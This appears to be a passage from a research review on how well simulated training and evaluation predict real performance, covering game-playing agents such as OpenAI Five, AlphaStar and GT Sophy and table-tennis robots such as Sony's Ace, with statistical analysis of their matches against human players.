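
| Policy | Three estimates from 20 real trials | Same trials plus simulation | 300 real trials |
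|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The combined estimates varied less and were always within 6 points of the reference, while the real trials alone missed it by up to 10. But three sets are too few to measure the improvement. For π0.5, the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points. Estimates from twenty real trials should have a standard deviation of about 10.7 points, so reducing it to 2.6 would require a correlation of roughly 0.97 between individual real and simulated trials. That is hard to believe, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain.

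Some savings outside robot arms have been much larger. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the weighted method with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 82.9%. Real drives alone would have needed 807 drives instead of 138 to reach the same precision.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot whose real and simulated speed errors had a correlation of 0.07. The researchers used 50 of the 200 paired trials to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials would then be as informative as 200 real ones. But the 50 training trials bring the total to 195, so the correction saved only about five trials. A learned correction is more useful when it can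 train on data from earlier policies, since those trials have already been run.

### What the method requires

The real trials must be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. Forty matches against club members can't support an estimate for the general public, no matter how many members of the public are simulated. The extra simulated trials must represent the same conditions, or the estimate will shift, as may have happened in SureSim's test. Luo and colleagues point out that driving data often over-represents interesting or dangerous situations. Trials of a game policy would have the same problem if the team invited only players likely to give the policy a good match.

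Each real trial also needs a simulated counterpart. For a robot arm, researchers recreate the object and its position. For a match, they model the particular opponent, perhaps from recordings of earlier games, and fix the model before the match. If they fit the model to the match itself, the paired simulations will look more accurate than the unpaired ones, and the correction will be wrong. A model of how someone plays in a first meeting is also a poor guide to how they play in a fifth, by which time they may have found a weakness in the strategy.

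Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) relax the pairing requirement in *X4Val*. They trained a network to predict from a photograph of two blocks whether a robot would stack them successfully, using 5,000 simulated attempts by another policy and 100 real attempts by the policy under test. They then applied it to 200 photographs of real arrangements that the robot never attempted. This made their estimate of the real success rate more precise, and they did not have to recreate each arrangement in the simulator. In a sports trial, the equivalent would be to predict results from a player's rating and playing style, then apply the prediction to many people who never face the robot. Both these people and those who play must still come from the population the claim is about.

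A pilot study can help show whether simulation is worth using, but a small one gives only a rough answer. If 20 paired matches show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.07, where simulation is nearly useless, to 0.77, where it would more than halve the number of real matches needed. *AnyRank* found that existing simulators and video models predicted real performance only weakly across large, diverse sets of starting positions, which is a reason to expect a correlation near the lower end in varied conditions.

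## What happened when game-playing agents met human players

When an agent and a person play the same video game, only the sim-to-human gap remains. OpenAI, DeepMind and Sony ran the best-known trials between 2017 and 2021, and several smaller teams have run trials since 2025.

Before each trial, the developers' evidence came mostly from games among their own agents. These games can show that a newer version beats an older one, but not how either ranks among human players.

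### Dota 2, one against one

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Some tournaments also include one-on-one matches. In 2017, OpenAI trained an agent for these matches by self-play. It tracked the agent's progress by playing versions of it against each other and rating them with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. On 11 August, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that the agent "beats the world's top professionals".

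OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that successive versions of its agent won 27 of 30 games against six professionals in one week, including all ten against Arteezy, one of the top players.

The three losses were more informative. A professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He lured the agent into a fight that looked winnable, then healed himself. OpenAI had trained the agent on a few dozen approved combinations of items, and an early wand was not among them. The other two losses were to Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, who beat the previous day's version 2–1 but lost 6–0 to the newest. OpenAI's statement that the agent was undefeated against him was therefore true only of the newest version.

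Through self-play, the agent had also developed a habit that was useful only against copies of itself. Two days before the announcement, it began to lose a lot of health at the start of each game. OpenAI found that it was baiting its copies into attacking too aggressively. The developers temporarily used an older version for the opening, and the agent learned to counter the bait through further self-play.

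OpenAI then let people at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the agent, using any tactic they liked. They found three kinds of exploit:

- drawing the computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map, until the agent's defensive tower fell;
- buying two items that gave a large speed advantage, and using it to get an early kill and then a second;
- landing several difficult spells in the opening moments.

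The last of these took a lot of skill, but the players who managed it had lower ratings than five of the six professionals. OpenAI didn't publish the agent's win rate at this event, so it is unclear how common such wins were.

### OpenAI Five and the public Arena

OpenAI next trained OpenAI Five, an agent for the full five-against-five game. In 2018 it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI (2019) says that both this agent and DeepMind's StarCraft agent had beaten good professionals in private before losing live matches. After more training, the April 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version. This comparison favoured the new version, since the older one had trained before the game's rules changed.

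On 13 April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The Wilson interval for a win rate based on two wins in two games is 34% to 100%, so the match alone doesn't show that the agent would usually beat OG. The game was also restricted. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and that the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent reached only about the top 5% of players with the added heroes.

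Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the Arena, a public event lasting a little over three days, and invited people to find out how exploitable the agent was. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some of them before the fighting began. Excluding these games, the agent won 99.0%.

Only 29 teams accounted for the 42 human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, the chance of any team winning three in a row would be less than one in a hundred, so some teams were much better against this agent than the overall rate suggests. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the first team to beat the agent as Alpha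 Red, a professional team from Thailand.

Teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. That works out at about 175 games played, or six per team, compared with an average of just over two for the other teams. The 24% overstates how good these teams were, because it counts only teams that won a game. More practice may have helped them, or stronger teams may have kept playing.

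Most teams therefore met the agent only two or three times, and OpenAI retired it from competition afterwards. The Arena is strong evidence that a typical team had almost no chance of winning, but the few teams that won had little time to develop a reliable way to beat the agent.

### AlphaStar: from an exhibition to an anonymous test

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players, usually one against one, gather resources, build armies and fight. Each player uses one of three "races", which play very differently. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league of agents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others.

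In December 2018, a preliminary version of the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar won all five of its games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* lists several conditions that favoured the agent. Unlike people, it did not have to move a camera around the map to see its units, and it faced looser limits on how fast it could act. All the games used one map and one race, and TLO played a different race professionally. MaNa later beat a prototype that used a camera.

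DeepMind's second test, in 2019, removed most of these advantages. The agent used a camera view, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. It played ranked games on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where the matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. The agent used anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed to take part but didn't know which games were against it. Most players had agreed, so the opponents were probably fairly typical.

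A matchmaking system pairs players of similar strength, so a strong player may win only slightly more than half of their games. The useful result is the rating, which Battle.net calls MMR. DeepMind tested three stages of training:

| Version | Ranked games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating human games | 30 | Above 84% of players |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | In the top 0.5% |
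| After 44 days in the league | 30 more | In the top 0.2% |

Each later version did better against people, matching the ranking from DeepMind's internal games. But the internal results gave little idea of how strong a version would be against people. After imitation alone, the agent for one race, Protoss, won 96% of its games against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, yet it was only a fairly good player on Battle.net. Internal ratings were also hard to interpret because agents beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agents in the league, across all three races, formed about three million such cycles, and all but about 200 involved at least one agent trained to exploit others.

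The agent's final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. TLO's was about 6,335. Under Battle.net's formula, a player's chance of beating an opponent rated d points lower is Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would be expected to win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg agent. With 30 games per race, each of the agent's ratings has a margin of error of at least 250 points, so the Protoss agent could well have been better than TLO. Still, a 5–0 win suggests a much stronger agent than these ratings do. The exhibition agents were not the same as the rated ones, but the exhibition's unusual conditions probably account for much of the difference.

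Anonymity stopped people from changing their style because they were facing a machine, but it also stopped them from studying the agent and returning with a plan. Because people had identified the agent after 50 games, the team ended the second stage early and spread the final games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how exploitable the agent was under repeated play. MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), said that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". The test is good evidence that AlphaStar was stronger than nearly all players who met it unprepared, but it leaves open whether they could have learned to beat it.

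### Gran Turismo Sophy: fast alone, beaten in traffic

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe tests on 2 July 2021 of Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, both driving fast laps alone and racing in traffic. In the time trials, Sophy beat three of the world's best drivers, one on each of three tracks. On the track where people came closest to matching it, its average lap was about as fast as the best human lap on record. Sophy reacted in 23–30 milliseconds, much faster than a person, but versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still drove laps faster than any human's on that track.

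In the team races, four copies of Sophy competed against four top Japanese drivers on each track. Teams scored points for finishing positions, with double points in the last race. The human team won 86–70, although Sophy was faster on an empty track.

J. Christian Gerdes, a referee for the journal who has worked on full-size automated race cars, suggested an explanation in his report, which is included in the *Peer Review File*. Three Sophys had run close together in one race and dropped behind the other cars, and he suspected that they were wasting time on badly timed attempts to pass. The training reward covered only a short period, so it encouraged a car to fight for seventh place when an experienced driver would follow the car ahead and catch up with the pack. Races between copies could easily hide this fault, because every car in the race has it.

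Wurman and colleagues describe another limitation of racing only against copies. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would before a difficult corner, and if the Sophy behind doesn't allow for this, it hits the person's car and gets a penalty. This is only one plausible reason for the July defeat, because they don't say it caused the defeat and the July agent had already trained against some selected older policies as well as copies.

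For a rematch on 21 October, the team enlarged the neural network, adjusted the inputs and rewards, and improved the training situations and the mix of opponents. In July, Sophy had used separate policies for driving alone and in traffic, but now one policy did both, except at the start of the hardest track. Sophy won 104–52. Since the team changed so much at once, the two results don't show which change mattered most. Later agent-only experiments support training against a mix of opponents. A version trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

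The team used simulated races mainly to narrow down the candidates for the October race. It saved policies throughout training, compared them in agent-only races and set exercises, and then had human test drivers race against the finalists. The races with test drivers exposed a problem at the start of the hardest track. Eight Sophys could get through the first tight corners fairly smoothly, but a mixed field of people and Sophys always bumped into each other. Even with a policy chosen for that start, the leading Sophy collided with a person in the October race, slid off and fell to last place before recovering to win.

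The October margin is uncertain because there were only three official races against four people, though Sophy's large lead in lap times makes it believable. The result is weaker evidence about tactics, since a much faster car can get in front and stay there. Gerdes suggested racing people against earlier, slower versions of Sophy whose lap times matched theirs. A win would then have to come from skilful passing.

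### Trials since 2025

Two recent projects beat the strongest available players, one of them at Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other. Earlier Stratego programs had not reached the level of the best people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that an agent called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Twenty games are plenty to show that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer, who had some chance to learn from one game to the next, but they tested it against only one person's style.

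The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) played both a varied set of opponents and a long series against the best. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map to capture the opponent's general. The agent played on the public ladder, the game's system of ranked matches, for about two months in 2026 and won 946 of 1,147 games. Ladder games are usually hard to compare across players, so the team recalculated everyone's rating from 173,776 games among 14,616 players. The agent was rated strongest under every method the team tried.

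The agent also won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player, shimatetsu. If either player had found a trick that worked every time, the agent would have lost many more games, unless the discovery came near the end. These results are much better evidence against an easy exploit than AlphaStar's 30 anonymous games per race, although a few hundred games could still miss a flaw that only an unusual player would look for.

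A small improvement in simulation can be hard to confirm in real play. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tested a native and a scaled version of a Pokémon agent. The scaled version won 59.6% of its games against the native one in the team's own tests. On the public ladder, the scaled version won 56.0% of its games and the native version 53.1%, which the paper describes as no noticeable edge.

The trial was too small to show whether the forecast had failed. Under the Elo formula, a 59.6% win rate against the native version is worth about 68 Elo points, which should raise the win rate on the ladder from 53.1% to about 63%. The observed gain was 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gain could still have been 9 or 10 points. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would have taken about 420 games per version, but each version played fewer than 180.

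The native version's ladder rating briefly reached 1,492, which put it in the top 500, but it dropped out within ten matches. The team reported 1,350–1,400, the range both accounts kept returning to. Reporting the peak would have repeated the mistake of picking the best of many noisy scores.

*Build, Don't Play* (2026) covers 392 public-ladder games of Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a card-based strategy game, played by a program that language-model agents developed. Of the 388 games with a recorded finishing position, 96 had at least one failure in the connection between the program and the game. The team identified these games from error flags before looking at the results, and published figures with and without them. Without these steps, excluding a quarter of the games could have given the developers a lot of freedom to improve the score.

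### Which trials found the weaknesses

Agent-only results predicted fairly well which version was better when the difference was large, as with AlphaStar's three stages and the two versions of OpenAI Five, but they predicted poorly whether an agent would beat people. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Sophy each lost a public contest before their teams produced versions that won. The trials against people also differed greatly in how well they could expose a weakness.

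| Trial | Human side | Games | Opportunity to study the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 one-on-one, professionals | 6 players | 30 | A few games each | Agent won 27 |
| Dota 2 one-on-one, open event | Tournament visitors | Over 1,000 | Repeated attempts, any tactic | Three kinds of exploit |
| OpenAI Five against OG | 1 team | 2 | Very little | Agent won both |
| OpenAI Five Arena | 3,193 teams | 7,257 | Just over three days | 29 teams won at least once |
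| AlphaStar, final ladder test | Matched ranked players | 90 | Almost none | Top 0.2% |
| Sophy, July 2021 team races | 4 drivers | 3 races | Very little | People won 86–70 |
| Generals.io, top two players | 2 players | 306 | Months | Agent won 221 |

Sophy's problems in traffic appeared within three races because they came up in ordinary racing against good drivers. Rare weaknesses take many more opponents to find. In the Arena, 29 of 3,193 teams won (about 0.9%). A trial with ten randomly chosen teams would have had about a 9% chance of including a winning team, and it would take roughly 330 teams to raise that chance to 95%. Choosing stronger teams would improve the odds, but the Dota 2 one-on-one exploits and the KataGo attacks show that the best players don't necessarily find the flaws. People who are free to lose many games while trying odd tactics may be better at finding them than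 a champion who has to win the next game.

A loss also means something different when opponents have an incentive to find weaknesses. A ladder player who meets an anonymous agent once is trying to win an ordinary game, so the result measures the agent's ordinary play. An invited crowd trying to break the agent gives a more pessimistic estimate of its performance, which is the relevant one if the agent will face opponents who can study it. Neither result can replace the other, and only OpenAI's Dota 2 projects included both ordinary matches against professionals and an open invitation to find exploits.

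These successes probably overstate how often agents trained in simulation beat people, because teams are more likely to arrange and publish a match against a champion when they expect to win. OpenAI and Sony also tested their agents against people during development and used the results to improve them, so their final victories support training in simulation with regular human tests, not relying on simulated scores alone.

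## Robot table tennis: from simulated training to umpired matches

Unlike a video-game agent, a table-tennis robot that plays against people faces the sim-to-real gap as well as the sim-to-human gap. Researchers at Google and Sony AI have each taken robots from simulated training to competitive matches. In training, both groups simulated only the balls an opponent might hit, not the opponent, and the robots learned to return them one at a time.

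### Refitting the human model as people play

Google's first attempt was the cooperative rallying robot of Abeyruwan and colleagues, whose model of a player was a set of ranges for the ball's position, velocity and landing point. Because people's shots change once a robot can return them, the team updated the model and the policy in turn:

1. Record a player hitting balls across the table while the robot does nothing, and fit the ranges to those shots.
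2. Train a policy in simulation to return balls drawn from the ranges.
3. Put the policy on the robot and continue training for about two hours while the same player tries to keep the rally going.
4. Add the player's new shots to the data, refit the ranges and go back to the simulator.

The team did three rounds of this with each of five players. After one round, the fastest sideways ball speed in each player's model was 1.8 to 3.4 times its initial value. The next round added at most 17%. The initial models, based on people hitting balls past an idle robot, had missed many of the shots they play in a rally.

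For comparison, each player also trained a policy with the same amount of time on the real robot but only one round in the simulator, using the first model. The players then tried 50 rallies with each policy without knowing which was which. Rallies with the three-round policy were about 70% longer for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players. For the one advanced player, the one-round policy did far better. The researchers suspect that the three-round policy hit fast topspin shots, which the player returned even faster. The simulator left out spin, so the robot had little practice with such balls.

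A third policy trained in simulation on the refitted model from the start. It had only 35% of the others' time on the real robot but did about as well with beginners and intermediate players as the three-round policy, so most of the gains probably came from having a better model of the player. When two people new to it tried each policy, rallies kept about 70% of their length with the three-round policies, compared with 30% with the simpler method.

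Four of the five players had co-written the paper, and each trained only one policy of each kind, so the percentages are rough. A long rally also depends on both players trying to keep the ball in play, whereas an opponent in a match tries to end the rally.

### Twenty-nine matches with modified rules

Much of the same team then studied competitive play in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*. The researchers first changed the model of the human player. The old model drew each number describing a shot separately from its range, which produced balls that nobody hits, such as very fast ones with heavy underspin (backward spin). The new simulator started from recorded shots and altered them only slightly, keeping each shot's position, speed and spin together.

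The first 2,585 shots came from 40 minutes of play between people and from a ball-throwing machine. The team trained policies on these shots, had people play against the robot, added those people's shots to the dataset and trained again. After seven rounds over three months, with more than 50 opponents, the dataset held 14,241 rally shots. The policies ran on the robot after training only in simulation, which is called *zero-shot transfer*.

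Each policy learned to return a single ball. The finished robot had 17 policies, including ones for forehands, backhands, shots aimed left or right, and returns of serve. A separate controller chose a policy for each incoming ball, using hand-written rules and a running record of which ones were working against the current player.

In the matches, the robot's results depended heavily on the opponent's level.

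| Opponents | Matches | Robot's wins | 95% interval for win rate | Points won by robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 7 | 7 | 65–100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 11 | 6 | 28–79% | 50% |
| Advanced players | 11 | 0 | 0–26% | 34% |

The researchers describe this as amateur human-level play, which fits the results in the table, but the matches differed from ordinary table tennis. The robot could not serve, so the person served every point, and nobody could score until the robot had returned the serve. Some of the better players used this rule to keep attempting risky serves, since they lost no points for failed ones. Everyone also had to use a special racket with tracking lights.

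The robot won every first game against beginners and intermediate players. The researchers suggest this was because people were still getting used to the robot, which some found loud and intimidating. In later games, the more skilled players noticed that it struggled with underspin. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. In the match data, the robot returned about half of the balls with moderate underspin and almost none with heavy underspin.

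Only 9% of the rally shots in the training data had underspin. The data came from people playing against earlier versions of the robot, and a competitive opponent looks for shots that are missing from such data. More rounds of data collection and training might have helped, since performance was still improving after the seventh.

### Simulated skills in real rallies

The paper also reports how often each of the 13 rally policies landed the ball on the opponent's side, in simulation and in the matches. The averages below weight each policy by the number of balls it hit.

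| Rally policies | Landed in simulation | Landed in matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nine forehands | 65% | 50% |
| Four backhands | 68% | 37% |

Backhands landed slightly more often than forehands in simulation but much less often in the matches. The policy with the highest simulated landing rate, 73%, was a fast forehand aimed to the right, which landed only 33% of its shots against people. Across all 13 policies, the correlation between simulated and real landing rates is about −0.3.

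This is not a proper paired evaluation, because the controller decided which policy faced which ball, opponents hit harder balls than the simulator did, and one policy hit only four balls in all the matches. With so few policies, the true correlation could be zero or slightly positive, but the comparison gives no sign that the simulator's estimates distinguished good shots from bad ones in match play. The controller relied on such estimates to choose a policy. The team had foreseen the problem, so before the matches it mixed results from 91 to 257 real balls per policy into the estimates. During each match, the robot also shifted towards whichever policies were landing the ball.

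### How Ace trained without an opponent

*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes Sony AI's robot Ace, which also learned from single shots. Ace has eight joints and can slide its arm along two rails. Nine cameras locate the ball, and three more measure its spin from the rotation of its printed logo. Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to see and start to react, compared with about 230 for an elite player.

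Each training shot in the simulator starts with a ball that has just left an imaginary opponent's racket. About 60% of these balls come from statistical models fitted to recorded shots by beginners, coaches and elite players, with elite players supplying the largest share. The other 40% come from a synthetic set that covers a wider range of shots than people usually hit. Every 32 milliseconds, the policy uses the latest noisy measurements of the ball to choose each joint's next target position and velocity. The shot ends when the racket meets the ball, the ball gets past the robot, or the arm is about to hit something.

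The reward then depends on what happened:

- If the robot missed, it earns more the closer its racket came to the ball.
- If it hit the ball but failed to return it, it earns more the closer the ball came to the table.
- If it returned the ball, it earns more for qualities such as speed, spin or landing near a chosen spot.

The team trained ten policies with different mixtures of these rewards. None of the rewards is for winning the point, because a shot wins only if the opponent fails to return it, and the simulator has no opponent. Dürr and colleagues call this a key challenge, writing that without a model of human behaviour "the true objective function (that is, winning or losing) is not accessible". Ace therefore trained on a surrogate objective, as Mohan's tennis agent partly did with its small rewards for keeping the ball in play.

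The surrogate doesn't distinguish a clever shot from one that is only difficult. A fast ball to the left corner earns the same reward whether the opponent is standing there or at the other end of the table, and the policies don't receive the opponent's position. Tactics entered only through Ace's choice of policy for each shot. In some games it kept to one policy, and in others it chose at random or by rules about the incoming spin. In some games against professionals, it used a model trained on elite players' matches to predict which shot was most likely to win the point. That model was the only part of the rally system that learned from points won and lost.

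The rally policies were trained entirely in simulation, but the simulator relied heavily on human play. Its training balls imitated shots hit by people, and data from real games were used to fit the racket's bounce and to train a small network that corrected the remaining errors.

The team tested serves more directly against people. A search program found promising serves in simulation, and the real robot then hit them to expert players, who tried to return them. The team kept a serve only if the players found it hard enough and the robot, over at least 20 attempts, failed to produce it correctly no more than 5% of the time.

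### The matches of April 2025

Ace played five elite players, whom the paper defines as competitive athletes with more than ten years of intensive training, and two professionals from Japan's T.League, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. These matches were much closer to the real sport than the earlier robot's. Ace served, its opponents used their own rackets, the court was full-sized and two licensed umpires judged the points. There were two main differences from standard play. As in the T.League, the first player to 11 won a game without needing a two-point lead. Ace also tossed and hit the ball with the same arm when serving, which the official rules allow for some players with disabilities.

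Ace won three of its five matches against elite players and seven of the 13 games. The 95% Wilson interval for the match win rate is 23% to 88%, so the matches show that Ace could beat elite players but not that it was better than most of them. Against professionals, it lost both matches and won one of seven games. Two losses in two matches are compatible with a true win rate from 0 to 66%, although the game scores suggest that the rate was well below half.

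Ace mostly won points by getting one more ball back, which fits the objective it trained on. Rallies in its matches averaged 5.0 shots, compared with 3.9 in matches between people. The human players' winning shots were faster than their other returns, but Ace's were not. Ace returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to about 70 revolutions per second, but its return rate dropped sharply for balls faster than 16 metres per second.

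Ace's serves won 16 points outright against the elite players, whose serves won eight. Against the professionals, Ace's serves won four and the professionals' won seven.

Two details make the results harder to interpret. The team changed how Ace chose its shots between games, and in two games partway through, which the team says hurt performance. The 20 games therefore tested several versions of Ace's tactics. The Nature paper also says that all seven players were facing the robot for the first time, but Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, lists the elite player Mizuki Akagawa as having faced Ace before the April 2025 matches. Not all the matches were therefore first meetings, though one experienced opponent among seven doesn't change the overall picture.

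### Replaying real shots to a simulated robot

During the matches, Ace's sensors also recorded 139 serves and 484 rally strokes by human players. The team used these recordings to build a test partway between simulation and a real match. A program feeds a recorded shot to a policy, one sensor reading at a time, and simulates how the robot would move. When the simulated racket reaches the ball, or when the recording ends because the real Ace hit the ball, the program switches to simulated physics to determine whether the ball would have landed on the other side. The score is the percentage of shots returned.

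This test let the team measure the value of each design choice without inviting the players back. Policies trained without spin measurements still returned more than 65% of the shots, but did significantly worse than the standard ones. Policies trained with perfect sensors did worse on average than those trained with realistic noise. Training with the wrong sensor delay lowered the average score and made it vary more between training runs. The team trained three policies per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to luck.

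The incoming balls and the sensor errors are real, and every policy faces the same shots, so this test compares policies much better than a purely simulated score does. It still depends on the simulated contact between ball and racket, which is one of the hardest parts of the physics to simulate accurately. The shots came from only seven people, who were replying to the April 2025 version of Ace. If Ace had hit more sharply angled shots, for example, they would have hit different balls back. The test also counts returns, so a weak one that the opponent would have smashed scores the same as a winner.

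### Professionals in 2026

When the Nature paper came out in April 2026, Sony AI (2026) announced Ace as the first known robot "competitive with elite and professional-level human table tennis players". The matches in the paper don't support the "professional-level" part, but later ones do. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of every match Ace played against eight professionals between February and April 2026, all best of three games. The company counts wins over seven of the eight.

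| Player | Best world ranking (separate for men and women) | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi (woman, two sessions) | 32 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0 of 3 | No |

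Ace won 17 of the 24 matches (71%) and 37 of the 53 games. A year earlier, it had won one of seven games against the professionals Ando and Sone. They had reached 29th and 205th in their respective rankings, so they were roughly as strong as the later opponents, and the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

"Seven of eight" is a generous count because it treats a player as beaten after a single lost match. Ryuzaki, for example, counts as beaten after losing one match to Ace and winning two. Ace won most of its matches against five of the eight players, split two with Igarashi, and lost most or all of its matches against the other two. Shiomi played two sessions, making nine in all, and Ace won at least one match in eight of them. eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* gives three wins over professionals by March 2026, which is the number of professionals Ace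 had beaten by then with outside umpires present.

Five of the nine sessions, which Sony calls internal assessments, had no outside umpires, but this seems to have made little difference. Ace won seven of ten matches with outside umpires and ten of 14 without. Opponents mattered much more. Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and four of ten against men, though there were only four players in each group. After losing to Ace, Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, who can break through its defence with stronger serves and more power. One likely weakness is spin. In Sony's measurements, Ace now hits the ball about as fast as these professionals but can't match their highest spin.

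Most players played Ace two or three times, so the 24 matches are not independent. Averaging Ace's win rates against each of the eight players gives 71%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 100%. Ace can beat many professionals, but its average win rate against them is still very uncertain.

The results also come mainly from people who were new to the robot. Sony says all eight were playing Ace for the first time, though Shiomi returned three weeks later and lost both matches. Newcomers are at a particular disadvantage against a robot. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions and expectations but could not do this with Ace. Practice might remove some of that disadvantage, as it did for players who discovered the earlier robot's trouble with underspin. According to Sony's project website, one elite player, Miyu Sasaki, has returned for multiple matches since April 2025. Her results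 over time would be more useful for this question than another first meeting with a champion.

### What changed between the two sets of matches

Several of Sony's improvements came directly from matches against people. The team added shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal tests against professionals to the balls that Ace trained on. It used the same data to improve its simulation of how the ball flies and bounces off the table and racket. Ace had to play stronger people to collect examples of how they play, the same circular problem that Abeyruwan and colleagues faced with amateurs.

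The change to the serves shows how a simulator's assumptions can fail. In 2025, every simulated serve started from the same toss, but real tosses vary slightly, so many serves that worked in simulation failed on the robot. For 2026, the team searched for serves that worked with many slightly different tosses, a form of domain randomisation, and far fewer failed. Ace could then use a wider variety of serves in its matches. The search also became more efficient, and the team mirrored every serve so that Ace could use it from either side.

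Other changes had less to do with the simulator's accuracy. A single, larger network replaced the collection of policies and could play nine kinds of shot, from three directions and three types of spin. A new reward encouraged Ace to move early towards where it would hit the ball. Engineers removed more than four kilograms from the robot and fitted stronger motors to two joints. The cameras' delay fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

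All of this changed at once, so the results can't show which improvement mattered most. None of the changes Sony describes adds a simulated opponent, so Ace was still trained on a surrogate objective when it beat professionals. That is strong evidence that a surrogate can be good enough when the robot's shots are fast, varied and reliable. A robot that also learned where to place the ball might win more often, so the surrogate may not be the best objective.

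### A strategy that trained to win

Simulating the opponent allows a robot to be rewarded directly for winning. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with Unitree's G1 humanoid robot in *From Hitter to Player*. They separated the skill of hitting the ball from the choice of where to send it.

The robot first learned to send single balls to a chosen landing point. Two simulated robots then rallied, still aiming at random points, to practise against the kinds of balls that rallies produce. Finally, the researchers froze the hitting skill and trained a second policy to choose among nine landing zones. Its inputs are the recent path of the ball, the positions of both players and where it last aimed. Its reward is 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, plus small amounts for legal returns and, early in training, for landing the ball in the chosen zone.

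The team tested this strategy in simulation against three simple rules, with the same robot and hitting skill on both sides. Each comparison covered 1,600 points.

| Opponent's rule | Points won by the learned strategy |
|---|---|
| Always aim for the middle | 89% |
| Aim at a random zone | 82% |
| Aim for the zone farthest from the other player | 73% |

The two sides differed only in where they aimed, so the learned strategy must have caused the difference in results. It tended to aim away from the opponent and from its own previous target. This experiment is stronger evidence about tactics than Ace's matches, because Ace's speed and consistency could have won many of its points whatever its tactics.

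But the evidence applies only to a simulated opponent with the body of a G1. A person may reach balls that the G1 can't, or may guess where the next one is going. The three rules are also weak opponents, and only the last depends on the other player's position. A new attacker trained against the frozen strategy, like those that found weaknesses in KataGo, would be a harder test.

On the real robot, the same strategy won all three reported games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. It won 33 of 52 points, or 63%. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 50% to 75%, and it would apply only to this player. The player scored more points in each successive game, perhaps because they were learning, but three games are too few to distinguish learning from luck.

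These games show that the whole system works on a physical robot, at least against this player. We can't tell from them whether the strategy helped, because the team reported no games in which the real robot used one of the simple rules. A robot that returns the ball reliably could beat a casual player even if it always aimed for the middle.

The strategy may also matter less in reality than in simulation. In single-ball tests in the simulator, the robot legally returned 99.2% of balls, so careful placement was one of the few ways to win a point. If a real robot misses more often, more points will end in errors unrelated to tactics. Dong and colleagues measured the real robot's accuracy only on returns that landed on the table, so their figures don't show how often it missed. Their simulator also left out spin, which skilled players used to beat the 2024 robot.

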